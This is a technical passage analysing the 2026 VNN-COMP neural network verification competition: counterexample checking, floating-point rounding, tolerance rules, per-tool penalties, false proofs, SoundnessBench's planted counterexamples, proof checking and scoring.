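These figures come from a simulation on recorded runs and don't appear to include the computation needed for training. Each benchmark and tool had its own classifier, trained on 80% of the instances, all of which had already run to completion or to the time limit. This makes the method impractical for a new benchmark with 60 instances. It is better suited to verifying 10,000 images on one network, where a user could run the first few hundred in full, train the classifier on those runs, and apply it to the rest.

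### Configuration, hardware and startup time

Poor settings may also cause a timeout. Users can choose how a verifier computes bounds, which neurons it splits first and how many cases it processes at once, and the best choice varies between networks. König, van Rijn and Hoos automated the choice for verifiers based on mixed-integer programming. They built a portfolio of solver configurations tuned for verification, which reduced processor time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus.

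In a paper for the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification, Kaulen and Hoos applied automated configuration to α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues cite the paper for the complexity of configuring modern verifiers. The speedups for MIPVerify and Venus don't carry over to α,β-CROWN, which relies mainly on bound propagation. The NeuralSAT team instead uses the same settings for every benchmark. Anyone who tunes a tool should use instances outside the test set, because settings chosen on the test instances make the tool look better than it will be on new ones.

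Hardware affects the tools differently. In the competition, each team chooses one of three machines of equal cost:

- 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, without a graphics card
- 32 virtual processors and 128 GB, with a 24 GB graphics card
- 8 virtual processors and 61 GB, with a 16 GB graphics card

In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the second machine, and nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple used the first. PyRAT moved from the first machine in 2025 to the second in 2026 and came third both times, but the competing tools and the benchmarks had also changed, so the effect of the move can't be judged from its rank. Proposers should run their trials on one of these machines, since an instance that takes 90 seconds on a faster graphics card may not finish within a 100-second limit on these.

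Startup time matters most when time limits are short. The organisers measure it as each tool's shortest run on a set of trivial networks. In 2026 it ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT, and was 5.6 for α,β-CROWN. They extend the time limits to compensate, and the published runtimes seem to exclude startup, since some of α,β-CROWN's are as low as 0.31 seconds. Without the extension, startup would take up more than half of the 20 seconds that safeNLP allows ACT per instance. Over all 1,080 instances, startup would take about 3.3 hours for ACT and 16 minutes for nnenum. Users who run the tools themselves can avoid most of this delay by loading the program once for many instances, if the tool allows it.

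## Counterexamples that fail when they are checked

A tool loses 150 points if the counterexample behind its *sat* answer fails the organisers' check, but it loses none for a timeout. Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples on the regular track in 2026, of which 1,107 came from Agate, NeuralSAT and nnenum. The 1,135 also include false proofs, which the report does not count separately.

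### The check, step by step

The tool writes its counterexample to a text file in a format similar to VNN-LIB, with a value for every network input and output. The check then has four steps.

1. Read the input values from the file.
2. Compare each value with its lower and upper bound in the property file.
3. Run the network on these values in a fixed reference runtime, ignoring the outputs that the tool wrote down.
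4. Test the new outputs against the property.

A counterexample that fails the check is no evidence that the network is robust, because a valid one may lie right next to it.

### Inputs just outside the box

Attacks often find counterexamples on the edge of the box. Most decimal bounds have no exact single-precision equivalent, so rounding alone can push a value outside. A tool can avoid this by rounding upper bounds down and lower bounds up to single-precision numbers, which shrinks the box by a negligible amount.

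Without this precaution, a counterexample found by attacking an image network would almost always fail the check. If each value on a bound rounds outward half the time, a counterexample with k such values passes with probability 1/2^k, which is about 0.1% for ten values. An attack on a CIFAR-10 image can leave thousands of its 3,072 values on a bound.

Printing too few digits causes larger violations. If a value equals its upper bound of 0.12346 and the tool prints four decimals, the file contains 0.1235, which exceeds the bound by 0.00004.

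### Different outputs for the same input

Computers round after every floating-point operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In single precision, 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the 1 is too small to change the larger number, but gives 1 if the two large numbers are combined first. A graphics card splits long sums into parts and adds them in a different order from a CPU, and two libraries on the same CPU can also differ. Some graphics cards, including the A10G in the machine that most teams chose, can round the numbers in a convolution to about three significant digits for speed, and PyTorch allows this by default.

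The differences are usually small, so they matter mainly for counterexamples close to the boundary. For example, a rival class may lead by 0.00001 in the tool's run but trail by 0.00002 in the reference run. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants in the 2025 competition that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one kind of hardware but not on another. Binarised networks are more vulnerable to such disagreements because a flipped sign changes the scores by whole units.

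To avoid reporting a counterexample that fails when checked, a tool can first run each candidate through ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the candidate fails, the tool can continue the attack until the rival class leads by a larger margin, or return *unknown*.

### Missing values and conversion errors

A tool may report *sat* without writing a counterexample, or write a file that lists the values in the wrong order or leaves some out. Missing outputs are harmless if the organisers recompute them, but nobody can reconstruct missing inputs.

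Many tools don't search in the network's original input space, so they can make errors when converting a counterexample back to it. Some rescale every input range to [0, 1], and Agate merges the network and the property into a single model. If the original range is [14, 34] and the tool finds 0.75 on the rescaled range, the input value is 14 + 0.75 · 20 = 29. If the tool skips the conversion and writes 0.75, the value is far outside that range, even though the search succeeded.

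### Why a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem

Accepting inputs slightly outside the box would prevent many of these failures, but it would also enlarge the region the tools have to verify. In the one-input example from the first section, the margin is 1.3 − x for x above 0.5. At a radius of 1.2995, the smallest margin in the box is 0.0005, so the network is robust and a verifier can prove it.

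Now suppose that the checker accepts inputs up to 0.001 outside the box. Another tool returns x = 1.3004, where the margin is −0.0004. This input is 0.0009 outside the box, so the checker accepts it. The proof is correct for the original box and the counterexample is valid for the enlarged one, so both contradictory answers can count as correct. If the organisers instead treat the accepted counterexample as the ground truth, they penalise the tool that gave the correct proof.

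A small tolerance can have a large effect when a network has many inputs. If the margin changes by g_i per unit of input i, an extra τ on every input can lower it by as much as

τ · (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|).

With 3,072 inputs, an average slope of 0.1 and τ = 0.0001, the margin could fall by about 0.03. A tolerance has a greater effect when the property fixes most inputs. Some VGGNet16 instances perturb only one pixel, but the tolerance would allow small changes to all 150,528 input values.

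A tolerance on the outputs is much less risky, because letting a rival class fall short by 0.0001 shifts the required margin by 0.0001, no matter how many inputs the network has.

### The rules from 2021 to 2026

The VNN-COMP organisers have changed their handling of contradictory answers several times. The scoring script in *vnncomp2021 results*, the repository for the 2021 edition, has a setting for conflicts between tools, which changes how the script treats incorrect results.

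By 2024, according to Brix and colleagues, the organisers accepted a tool's claim of a violation if and only if the tool produced a valid counterexample. This is reasonable, since they can check a counterexample but not a proof. But if a tool finds a real violation and returns a damaged counterexample, another tool's false proof on the same instance may go unpenalised.

In 2024 the organisers recomputed the outputs, as they had in 2023, and again published an alternative ranking that penalised missing or incorrect outputs.

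Ladner and colleagues write that earlier editions allowed small violations of the constraints, up to a fixed tolerance. The disagreements between machines in 2025 led the organisers to calculate that year's results twice, once with zero tolerance and once with a small one. The only change was that NNV and nnenum, fifth and sixth in the main ranking of Kaulen and colleagues, swapped places in the alternative ranking.

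In 2026, the organisers adopted a single set of rules for checking counterexamples. They test the inputs against the original bounds with no tolerance, then run the network in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, with fixed versions of ONNX and Python. The verdict on a counterexample depends on both its inputs and the network's outputs.

| Inputs | Outputs in the reference run | Tool that answered *sat* | Tools that answered *unsat* |
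| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within the bounds | Satisfy the property exactly | Full points | Penalty |
| Within the bounds | Miss it by at most 0.0001 | Full points | No penalty from this counterexample |
| Within the bounds | Miss it by more than 0.0001 | Penalty | No penalty from this counterexample |
| Outside the bounds by any amount | Not relevant | Penalty | No penalty from this counterexample |

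The second row covers instances that are too close to call, where a *sat* and an *unsat* answer can both earn full points. (Ladner and colleagues also write that only exact counterexamples receive the regular score for a correct *sat* answer, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

Some benchmarks put counterexamples on the boundary by design. SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino, builds networks from 3-SAT formulas in a similar way to the NP-completeness proof, with inputs that must be 0 or 1. Any other value makes the second output positive, but the property requires it to be at most 0. If a tool returns 0.9999999 instead of 1, the second output may be slightly above zero. Such an answer can still be accepted within the tolerance, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool.

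Checking inputs more strictly than outputs is fair because a tool can keep the input values it writes within the bounds, but it can't control how ONNX Runtime rounds when computing the outputs.

The output tolerance is absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 doesn't change any classification, but it turns a shortfall of 0.00005 into 0.05, which exceeds the tolerance, so the counterexample fails. A proposer whose network produces very small or very large scores should take this into account.

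### What the reference run leaves unsettled

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is itself a finite-precision computation, so its result can differ from that of exact arithmetic. For example, suppose the original class scores 20.0000004 in exact arithmetic and the best rival scores 20. Single-precision numbers of this size are about 0.0000019 apart, so both scores round to 20. A tie counts as a violation, so the input passes as an exact counterexample. A tool that correctly proves the network robust in exact arithmetic can therefore still receive a penalty.

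Fixing the software versions makes the verdict reproducible, but it still depends on the implementation. The organisers run the check on the CPU of whichever machine the tool's team chose, so the hardware also varies. nnenum's counterexamples are therefore checked on a different processor from α,β-CROWN's, and numerical libraries often use different instructions on different processors. For an input almost exactly on the boundary, the verdict could depend on which tool submitted it.

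### Agate's 955 penalties

Agate, by David Shriver, received 955 penalties on the regular track and had no accepted counterexamples. Shriver attributes this partly to a last-minute post-processing bug that made the counterexamples invalid. He has since fixed the bug and added tests to detect similar ones.

The results support his explanation. Of the first 135 ACAS Xu instances, 42 have a counterexample, and Agate received penalties on exactly those 42. A tool that wrongly answered *unsat* on all 42 would receive the same penalties, but Agate doesn't seem to have answered *unsat* indiscriminately, because it left 54 of the 139 robust ACAS Xu instances unanswered.

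On safeNLP, 662 of the 1,080 instances have a counterexample, and Agate received 661 penalties. These were probably for counterexamples that failed when they were checked. False proofs are a very unlikely explanation, because Agate would have "proved" almost every instance that has a counterexample while proving only 162 of the 418 robust ones. Agate also runs an attack, and even SuperSimple's basic attack found valid counterexamples for all 662 instances.

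But damaged counterexamples can't account for every penalty. On three benchmarks, Agate received more penalties than there are instances that could have a counterexample, assuming α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Agate's penalties | Penalties on proved instances, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cGAN (image generation) | 21 | 8 | 18 | 5 |
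| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | 62 | 15 | 8 |
| nn4sys (database systems) | 194 | 194 | 1 | 1 |

At least 14 penalties were therefore for *sat* answers on instances that have no counterexample. A bug that only damaged valid counterexamples could not have caused these. Agate may have computed the network's outputs incorrectly or searched the wrong region, or the bug may have had other effects.

Checking a single counterexample with the competition's own code would probably have revealed the bug. In 2026, the organisers published their evaluation platform, which teams can install on their own servers. It runs a tool in a container just as the competition does, so a team can test the whole process, including its counterexample files, before submitting.

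### The penalties on safeNLP

NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on safeNLP and nnenum received 54, but the cause is less clear than in Agate's case. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, so the other tools' totals can be compared with these.

| Tool | Proofs (of 418) | Accepted counterexamples (of 662) | Penalties | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
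| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 86 | 31 |
| nnenum | 262 | 579 | 54 | 185 |

NeuralSAT left 28 robust instances unproved, so at least 58 of its penalties were on vulnerable instances, where a counterexample exists. On those, it either returned an invalid counterexample or wrongly answered *unsat*. nnenum left 156 robust instances unproved and produced no accepted counterexample for 83 vulnerable ones. Either group is large enough to contain all 54 of its penalties.

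Invalid counterexamples seem the more likely explanation for NeuralSAT's 86 penalties. SuperSimple's basic attack succeeded on all 662 vulnerable instances, so NeuralSAT's search probably found most of these violations too. If all the penalties were for invalid counterexamples on vulnerable instances, NeuralSAT would have detected 659 of the 662 violations.

It is harder to explain why those counterexamples would have failed, but something specific to the safeNLP files may be responsible. Small differences in the outputs can't be the reason, because a shortfall of up to 0.0001 carries no penalty. Rounding at the edge of the box is also unlikely to be a general problem, because NeuralSAT had 127 accepted counterexamples on CORA and 33 on CIFAR-100 with no penalties, even though those networks have at least 784 inputs and safeNLP's have only 30.

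False proofs remain possible, since rounding errors can also make a verifier's bounds wrong, and *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports unsound results from several leading verifiers. The competition's table of individual runs marks invalid counterexamples and false proofs with the same red cross, so readers can't use it to tell them apart. On ACAS Xu instance 49, for example, seven tools have an accepted counterexample, so the property is violated, but nnenum's cross doesn't show whether it returned an invalid counterexample or claimed that none existed.

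A rerun could show whether the stricter rule for inputs caused NeuralSAT's penalties. The reports list the same version of the tool for 2025 and 2026, so anyone could run that version on the 2026 safeNLP files and check its counterexamples with and without a tolerance.

The individual result files would show whether each tool's penalties were for an invalid or missing counterexample (an answer of *sat*) or for a false proof (*unsat*). In an invalid counterexample, an input that exceeds its bound by 0.00000001 suggests rounding, while one far outside its range suggests a conversion error.

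## False proofs of robustness and how to detect them

A false *unsat* answer is harder to catch than a false *sat* answer, because it comes with no evidence to check. The organisers can refute it only if some tool finds a counterexample; otherwise, the false proof earns full points.

In 2023, Marabou reported *unsat* on every ViT instance, and no other tool found a counterexample. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), Marabou's answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

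The competition tests a strong tool's proofs less often than the number of instances suggests. It exposes a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample that the first tool missed. Vibecheck settled 3,108 regular-track instances in 2026 without a penalty. The counts in Ladner and colleagues imply at least 22 instances on which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample and Vibecheck did not: 14 from traffic signs, six from SoundnessBench and two from malbeware. Vibecheck apparently gave no answer on any of them. Its record is consistent with sound bounds, but the competition has hardly tested them. An independent test would be especially useful because the team had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write the tool in two months.

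### How a false proof arises

**Implementation bugs.** α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which used to assume that an average-pooling window moves by its own width at each step. With a row of six values, a window of three and a step of two, the layer averages values 1 to 3 and values 3 to 5, but the library assumed that the second window covered values 4 to 6. Both versions produce two averages, so the mistake causes no error message. If the third value ranges over [−3, 3] and the others are 0, the true second average ranges over [−1, 1], but the library would have bounded it as exactly 0.

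NeuralSAT used the same library and therefore had the same bug. SuperSimple also builds on auto_LiRPA. When two of these tools both answer *unsat*, that is weaker evidence than the same answer from tools with separate code.

**Rounding in the bounds.** A bound is a long sum, so rounding errors can add up. For a sum of n products t_1 to t_n in single precision, the error is at most about

n · 0.00000006 · (|t_1| + … + |t_n|).

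For a sum of 3,072 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the worst-case rounding error is about 0.018 in single precision and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ in double precision. Actual errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel out, but a single-precision lower bound of 0.001 on the margin does not by itself prove robustness.

**A different network on the machine.** Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic can prove something that fails in use. Suppose the margin is

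m(x) = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

and x lies between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic the margin equals x, so the network is robust. In single precision, the computer rounds x away, as in the earlier sum with 100,000,000, and gets a margin of 0, so every input in the box counts as a violation. Training would hardly produce such weights, but ordinary networks have smaller discrepancies of the same kind, and these matter when the margin is close to zero.

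Some tools return *unsat* on statistical evidence rather than a proof. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's team claims only probabilistic guarantees for its method for larger networks, which is based on conformal prediction. n2v offers a similar method. If 3,000 random inputs from the box contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of inputs in the box violate the property, but robustness requires that none do. We can't tell from the published totals how many of NNV's 1,028 *unsat* answers, or n2v's 632, rest on such methods.

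### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues test for false proofs by training networks to have known counterexamples that a tool's own attack should miss. Their networks are small because a tool may time out on a large one without revealing its bugs.

For each network, the benchmark contains 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 values, each randomly assigned one of two class labels. Ten of these inputs have a counterexample chosen in advance by moving every value up or down by 98% to 100% of the perturbation radius. The counterexample therefore lies close to a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, which has about 4 · 10^22 corners in 75 dimensions. The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that *unsat* is always wrong.

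The training objective has two parts. One raises the wrong class's score at the planted point until it leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier to find. The other is adversarial training on all 20 inputs, which removes the counterexamples that a PGD attack can find. The two parts conflict, and training on only the latest attack result often undid earlier progress. The team therefore trained on the attack results from the last 300 epochs together.

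After 5,000 epochs, they attacked each instance containing a planted counterexample with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 PGD steps and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 stayed hidden, spread over 25 of the 26 networks. The counterexamples are hard to find partly because they lie so close to correctly classified inputs. On one network with a radius of 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026.

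Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They tested two versions of Marabou, and they ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two splitting strategies each. The table gives the number of false proofs on selected networks. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second for splitting on inputs.

| Network, radius, inputs | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
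| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pooling, 0.2, 75 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 0.5, 25 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 0.5, 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Tanh, 0.2, 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 0.2, 25 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 0.2, 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

The false proofs on average pooling led to the discovery of the bug in auto_LiRPA, which its developers have since fixed. The bug could easily have gone undetected, as the third row shows, because the same kind of layer produced no false proof in a network with ten hidden counterexamples. The cause of Marabou's 29 false proofs is still unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine.

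No verifier found a counterexample on any of the tanh or transformer networks. If the competition had used these instances under its usual rules, all 29 false proofs would have counted as correct.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs on the networks they supported, which did not include the transformers. This is only mild evidence that they are sound, because a tool that times out on a planted instance also produces no false proof. The evidence is stronger for tools that can prove more of the ordinary instances, and PyRAT proved only 25% of those on the networks with one convolution.

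### SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition

The competition used a smaller set in 2026, with two networks and 60 instances.

| Tool | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Penalties | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
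| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

SuperSimple's plain PGD attack found none of the planted counterexamples, so they were well hidden from basic attacks. α,β-CROWN found the most, but its team built the benchmark. Vibecheck, from an outside team, also found most of them, with 39.

Five tools each have exactly 14 accepted proofs, which suggests that 14 instances are robust and 46 are violated. If so, α,β-CROWN's one penalty and NeuralSAT's eight were all on violated instances, and each was for either a false proof or a counterexample that failed the check. Failed counterexamples are more plausible here than on most benchmarks because the planted points lie so close to the boundary.

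In 2026, the organisers did not yet use the planted answers for scoring, so a false proof on SoundnessBench drew no penalty unless another tool found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list known answers as a possible source of ground truth for future editions. Anyone who has the planted points can already compare them with each tool's *unsat* answers.

### Networks built from logical formulas

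SAT ReLU instead gets its known answers from 3-SAT formulas. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. A counterexample must have y_1 ≥ 1, which means that every clause is true, and y_2 ≤ 0, which means that every input is exactly 0 or 1.

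A small formula shows how this can work. (The benchmark's own weights may differ, and its clauses have three terms instead of two.) Take the four clauses

a or b; not a or b; a or not b; not a or not b.

Each assignment of true and false makes exactly one of them false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The first output is

y_1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a + b − 1).

Each ReLU corresponds to one clause and equals 1 when that clause is false, so y_1 is 0 at all four corners of the box. Without the last clause, y_1 would be 1 at a = b = 1, and the instance would be *sat*.

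At a = b = 0.5, every ReLU is 0 and y_1 is 1, so the second output has to exclude this point. It adds up one term for each variable x:

0.1 − ReLU(0.1 − x) − ReLU(x − 0.9).

This term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between.

### SuperSimple's 14 penalties and CORA's one

SuperSimple received 14 penalties on SAT ReLU, and rounding may explain them. In the triangle relaxation, the upper lines for the two ReLUs in the last formula are 0.1(1 − x) and 0.1x. The lower bound on each variable's term is

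0.1 − 0.1(1 − x) − 0.1x = 0.

The relaxation therefore allows y_2 = 0 at a = b = 0.5, where y_1 is 1. The same happens for every 3-SAT formula, because three terms of 0.5 add up to 1.5, which makes the clause's ReLU output zero. If the benchmark's networks have this form, a valid bound of this kind can't prove any of them robust without splitting.

SuperSimple doesn't split, yet it has 31 accepted proofs on this benchmark, while NNV and n2v have none. This may be because the exact lower bound on y_2 is 0 and rounding pushes the computed bound just above 0. In double precision, for example, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 - 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. A verifier with such an error in its bound would conclude that y_2 is positive on the whole box and return *unsat*, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

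The answer would be right by luck on unsatisfiable formulas and wrong on satisfiable ones. This fits the published results. SuperSimple received six penalties among the first 55 instances, all on satisfiable formulas. Over the whole benchmark, its attack failed to produce an accepted counterexample for 16 satisfiable formulas, enough to account for all 14 penalties.

Rounding is unlikely to have caused failed counterexamples, the alternative to false proofs, because the bounds 0 and 1 can be represented exactly in binary and output errors of up to 0.0001 carry no penalty. False proofs therefore seem more likely, though only SuperSimple's result files can confirm this. SuperSimple's method would still be sound in exact arithmetic.

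CORA has 50 accepted proofs, 49 accepted counterexamples and one penalty. The penalty must be for the one satisfiable formula without an accepted counterexample, but the totals don't show whether CORA reported *unsat* or returned an invalid counterexample.

SAT ReLU covers a narrow range of code. It tests only fully connected ReLU networks with exact thresholds, so it could not have exposed the average pooling bug.

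### ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformers

In 2026, ACT reported all 200 ViT instances robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark can't show whether ACT is right about the other 77, because its proposers had filtered out the images with known counterexamples. ACT's results elsewhere give some indication of its strength.

| Benchmark | Accepted proofs by ACT | Accepted proofs by α,β-CROWN |
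| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 200 | 123 |
| Distribution shift | 64 | 64 |
| malbeware | 120 | 121 |
| Relusplitter | 90 | 96 |
| ACAS Xu | 132 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 139 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35 | 127 |
| SAT ReLU | 1 | 50 |

ViT is the only benchmark on which ACT has more proofs than α,β-CROWN. ACT also entered TinyImageNet, VGGNet16 and Challenging Certified Training, but it is missing from their results, so it apparently settled nothing there. ACT could be unusually good at transformers, but it would also have to be weak on most other large image networks. Marabou's unsound 100% on ViT in 2023 is another reason to be cautious about ACT's ViT proofs.

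All 200 answers may still be correct. The proposers trained both networks against perturbations at least as large as those in the test, and the filter's PGD attack failed on every remaining image, so most of these images are probably robust. But we don't know whether ACT's computation established this or would have returned *unsat* regardless.

ACT's ten penalties don't establish whether it gave false proofs of robustness. Seven are on the distribution-shift benchmark, where ACT answered all 72 instances. Other tools found eight counterexamples there and ACT found one, so the penalties are probably for the other seven violated instances. If ACT answered *unsat* on those seven, it returned *unsat* on 71 of the 72 instances, much as it did on ViT. But it may have found the violations and written invalid counterexamples. It wrote at least two invalid counterexamples on ACAS Xu, where it has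 three penalties but only one violated instance for which it has no accepted counterexample.

Three inexpensive tests would tell us more:

- Run ACT on the images that the ViT filter discarded because the attack had found a counterexample. The networks and the radius stay the same, and every *unsat* is an error.
- Run it on the two transformers from Zhou and colleagues, which have 20 hidden counterexamples and follow the same modified design. At 100 seconds each, this takes at most 34 minutes.
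- Raise the radius on the original 200 images until an attack succeeds, and check whether ACT still returns *unsat*.

A single false *unsat* would show that ACT is unsound on these networks. If ACT made no mistakes and proved many images robust, its 200 answers would be much more credible.

### SobolBox's 204 *unsat* answers

The competition accepted 204 *unsat* answers from SobolBox, the sampling tool whose author calls such answers unsound.

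| Benchmark | Inputs | Accepted *unsat* answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 115 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 20 |
| cGAN | 5 | 9 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400–800 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN appears to have proved 203 of these 204 instances. The exception is in cGAN, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found 12 counterexamples and proved eight instances, which left one of the 21 open. SobolBox has nine accepted *unsat* answers there, so one must be for the instance that nobody else settled. It earned full points for that answer, although no tool had a proof.

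SobolBox's only two penalties are also in cGAN, on violated instances for which it has no accepted counterexample. Its search probably missed these violations. If so, two of its 206 *unsat* answers, or about 1%, were false. "High-confidence" is a fair description on problems with up to five inputs. The results provide almost no evidence about larger problems, since SobolBox returned no *unsat* answers on safeNLP's 30-dimensional boxes and didn't enter SoundnessBench.

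For benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a random discrete search and never returns *unsat*, because such a search can't prove that the property holds everywhere. Sampling a continuous box can't prove this either, but the competition has no answer that means "probably robust", so SobolBox can report that finding only as *unsat*. These *unsat* answers shouldn't be counted as proofs.

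### Comparing bounds with actual runs

A verifier's bounds are wrong if the network ever produces a value outside them. ACT's developers test for this with a method that Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui published in 2026. The program runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether each value lies within the range the verifier computed for it.

In the average pooling example, an input whose third value is 3 gives a second average of 1, but the computed range contains only 0. The check detects the bug in the layer where it occurs, even if the final answer is correct. It doesn't need a known counterexample, and each sample requires only an ordinary run of the network plus the comparisons.

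Samples can miss errors that affect only a few inputs. In the SAT ReLU example, the false bound puts y_2 slightly above 0, and it fails only at inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Random samples from inside the box would never reveal the error, so the tester should include corners and the end points of attacks. After a split, the sample must also belong to the case being checked, because otherwise its values may lie outside that case's bounds even when the bounds are correct.

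The method requires access to the verifier's intermediate bounds. ACT's description doesn't specify whether the check was active during the competition runs, so the check's existence is not evidence that the 200 ViT answers are correct.

After finding a false proof, a tester still has to locate its cause in a large network. Zhou and colleagues mention DelBugV (2023), a tool that shrinks a network step by step as long as the bug still appears.

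### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also write down why its answer is correct. For branch and bound, such a proof consists of a list of cases and a short calculation for each. In the one-input example from the first section, it would look like this:

1. The cases [−1, 0] and [0, 1] cover the whole box.
2. On [−1, 0], both neurons output 0, so m = 0.3.
3. On [0, 1], the first neuron outputs x and the second at most x/2, so m ≥ 0.3 + x − 2 · x/2 = 0.3.

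A checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each line bounds its neuron, and that the final numbers are positive. It can use exact fractions and doesn't have to search for the right splits or slopes. A bug in the search can slow the verifier or invalidate its proof, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false result.

The time and storage needed to check a proof depend mainly on its number of cases. A proof with a million cases and 1,000 coefficients per case takes about 8 GB in double precision, and the checker has to process all of it. Yang and colleagues' checker for binarised networks confirmed almost all of its proofs within the time allowed, but those networks had only binary inputs.

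Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) produced checkable proofs for ordinary networks in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. According to Zhou and colleagues, such methods depend on a specific verifier and can't test most independently developed tools. NeuralSAT's developers have since published work on generating and checking proofs. The competition can't demand proofs from every entrant until the tools can write them in a format that a common checker can read.

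A checked proof is valid for the network and property that the checker loaded. If the checker reuses the verifier's parser, both may load the same wrong problem. If the checker treats the network as a function on real numbers, the proof doesn't cover rounding errors that occur when the network runs.

### Bounds that allow for rounding

A verifier can prevent false proofs caused by its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the SAT ReLU example, the computed lower bound on y_2 would then be 0 or slightly less, so the tool would have to split or return *unknown*. This loosens the bounds slightly, so some robust instances with very small margins remain unproved.

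PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness without restriction in Kaulen and colleagues, but their 2026 description in Ladner and colleagues limits the claim to CPUs. Fast matrix routines for graphics cards generally round to the nearest representable number and don't let the caller choose a direction. By then PyRAT had moved to a machine with a graphics card, so the guarantee may not cover all 1,586 of its proofs from 2026. The published totals don't show which ones it computed on the CPU.

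Users of other tools can rerun the closest instances in double precision, which α,β-CROWN supports. This reduces the worst-case rounding error by a factor of about 500 million. A proof that disappears in the second run was probably due to rounding, though the rerun doesn't make the method rigorous.

Neither remedy covers the rounding in the deployed network. To cover it, the verifier must also bound how far each computed score can be from its exact value, and prove a margin larger than the combined errors of the two scores being compared. If each score could be off by 0.018, as in the worst-case estimate above, the margin would have to exceed 0.036.

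## Scoring the tools and reading a results table

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for each correct answer, whether *sat* or *unsat*, deducts 150 for each incorrect one, and gives nothing for a timeout, a crash or *unknown*. For each benchmark, the organisers add up each tool's points and scale the totals so that the best tool scores 100. A negative total becomes 0. The overall score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so the maximum on the regular track in 2026, which had 24 benchmarks, was 2,400.

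An *unsat* answer counts as correct unless some tool submits a counterexample that passes the check exactly.

### The break-even point

A tool with c correct answers and w penalties scores 10c − 150w points, which is negative once w exceeds c/15. It therefore breaks even when one in 16 of its answers (6.25%) draws a penalty. According to Ladner and colleagues, one tool was above this rate on safeNLP in 2026 and another was below it. SuperSimple is included for comparison.

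| Tool | Correct | Penalties | Share penalised | Points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralSAT | 963 | 86 | 8.2% | −3,270 | 0 |
| nnenum | 841 | 54 | 6.0% | 310 | 2.9 |
| SuperSimple | 823 | 0 | 0% | 8,230 | 76.2 |

Three more penalties would have pushed nnenum below zero too. The penalties probably decided third place for NeuralSAT. If it had returned *unknown* on those 86 instances, its safeNLP score would have been 89.2 and its overall score 1,814.7, just ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6. Most of these penalties were probably for invalid counterexamples.

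A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide when a tool should answer. If an answer is right with probability p, it earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 93.75%. A method that is right 99% of the time earns 8.4 points per answer, so reliable guesses score almost as well as proofs. Guessing *unsat* is even less risky, because a false *unsat* answer loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample.

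### How far guessing would get

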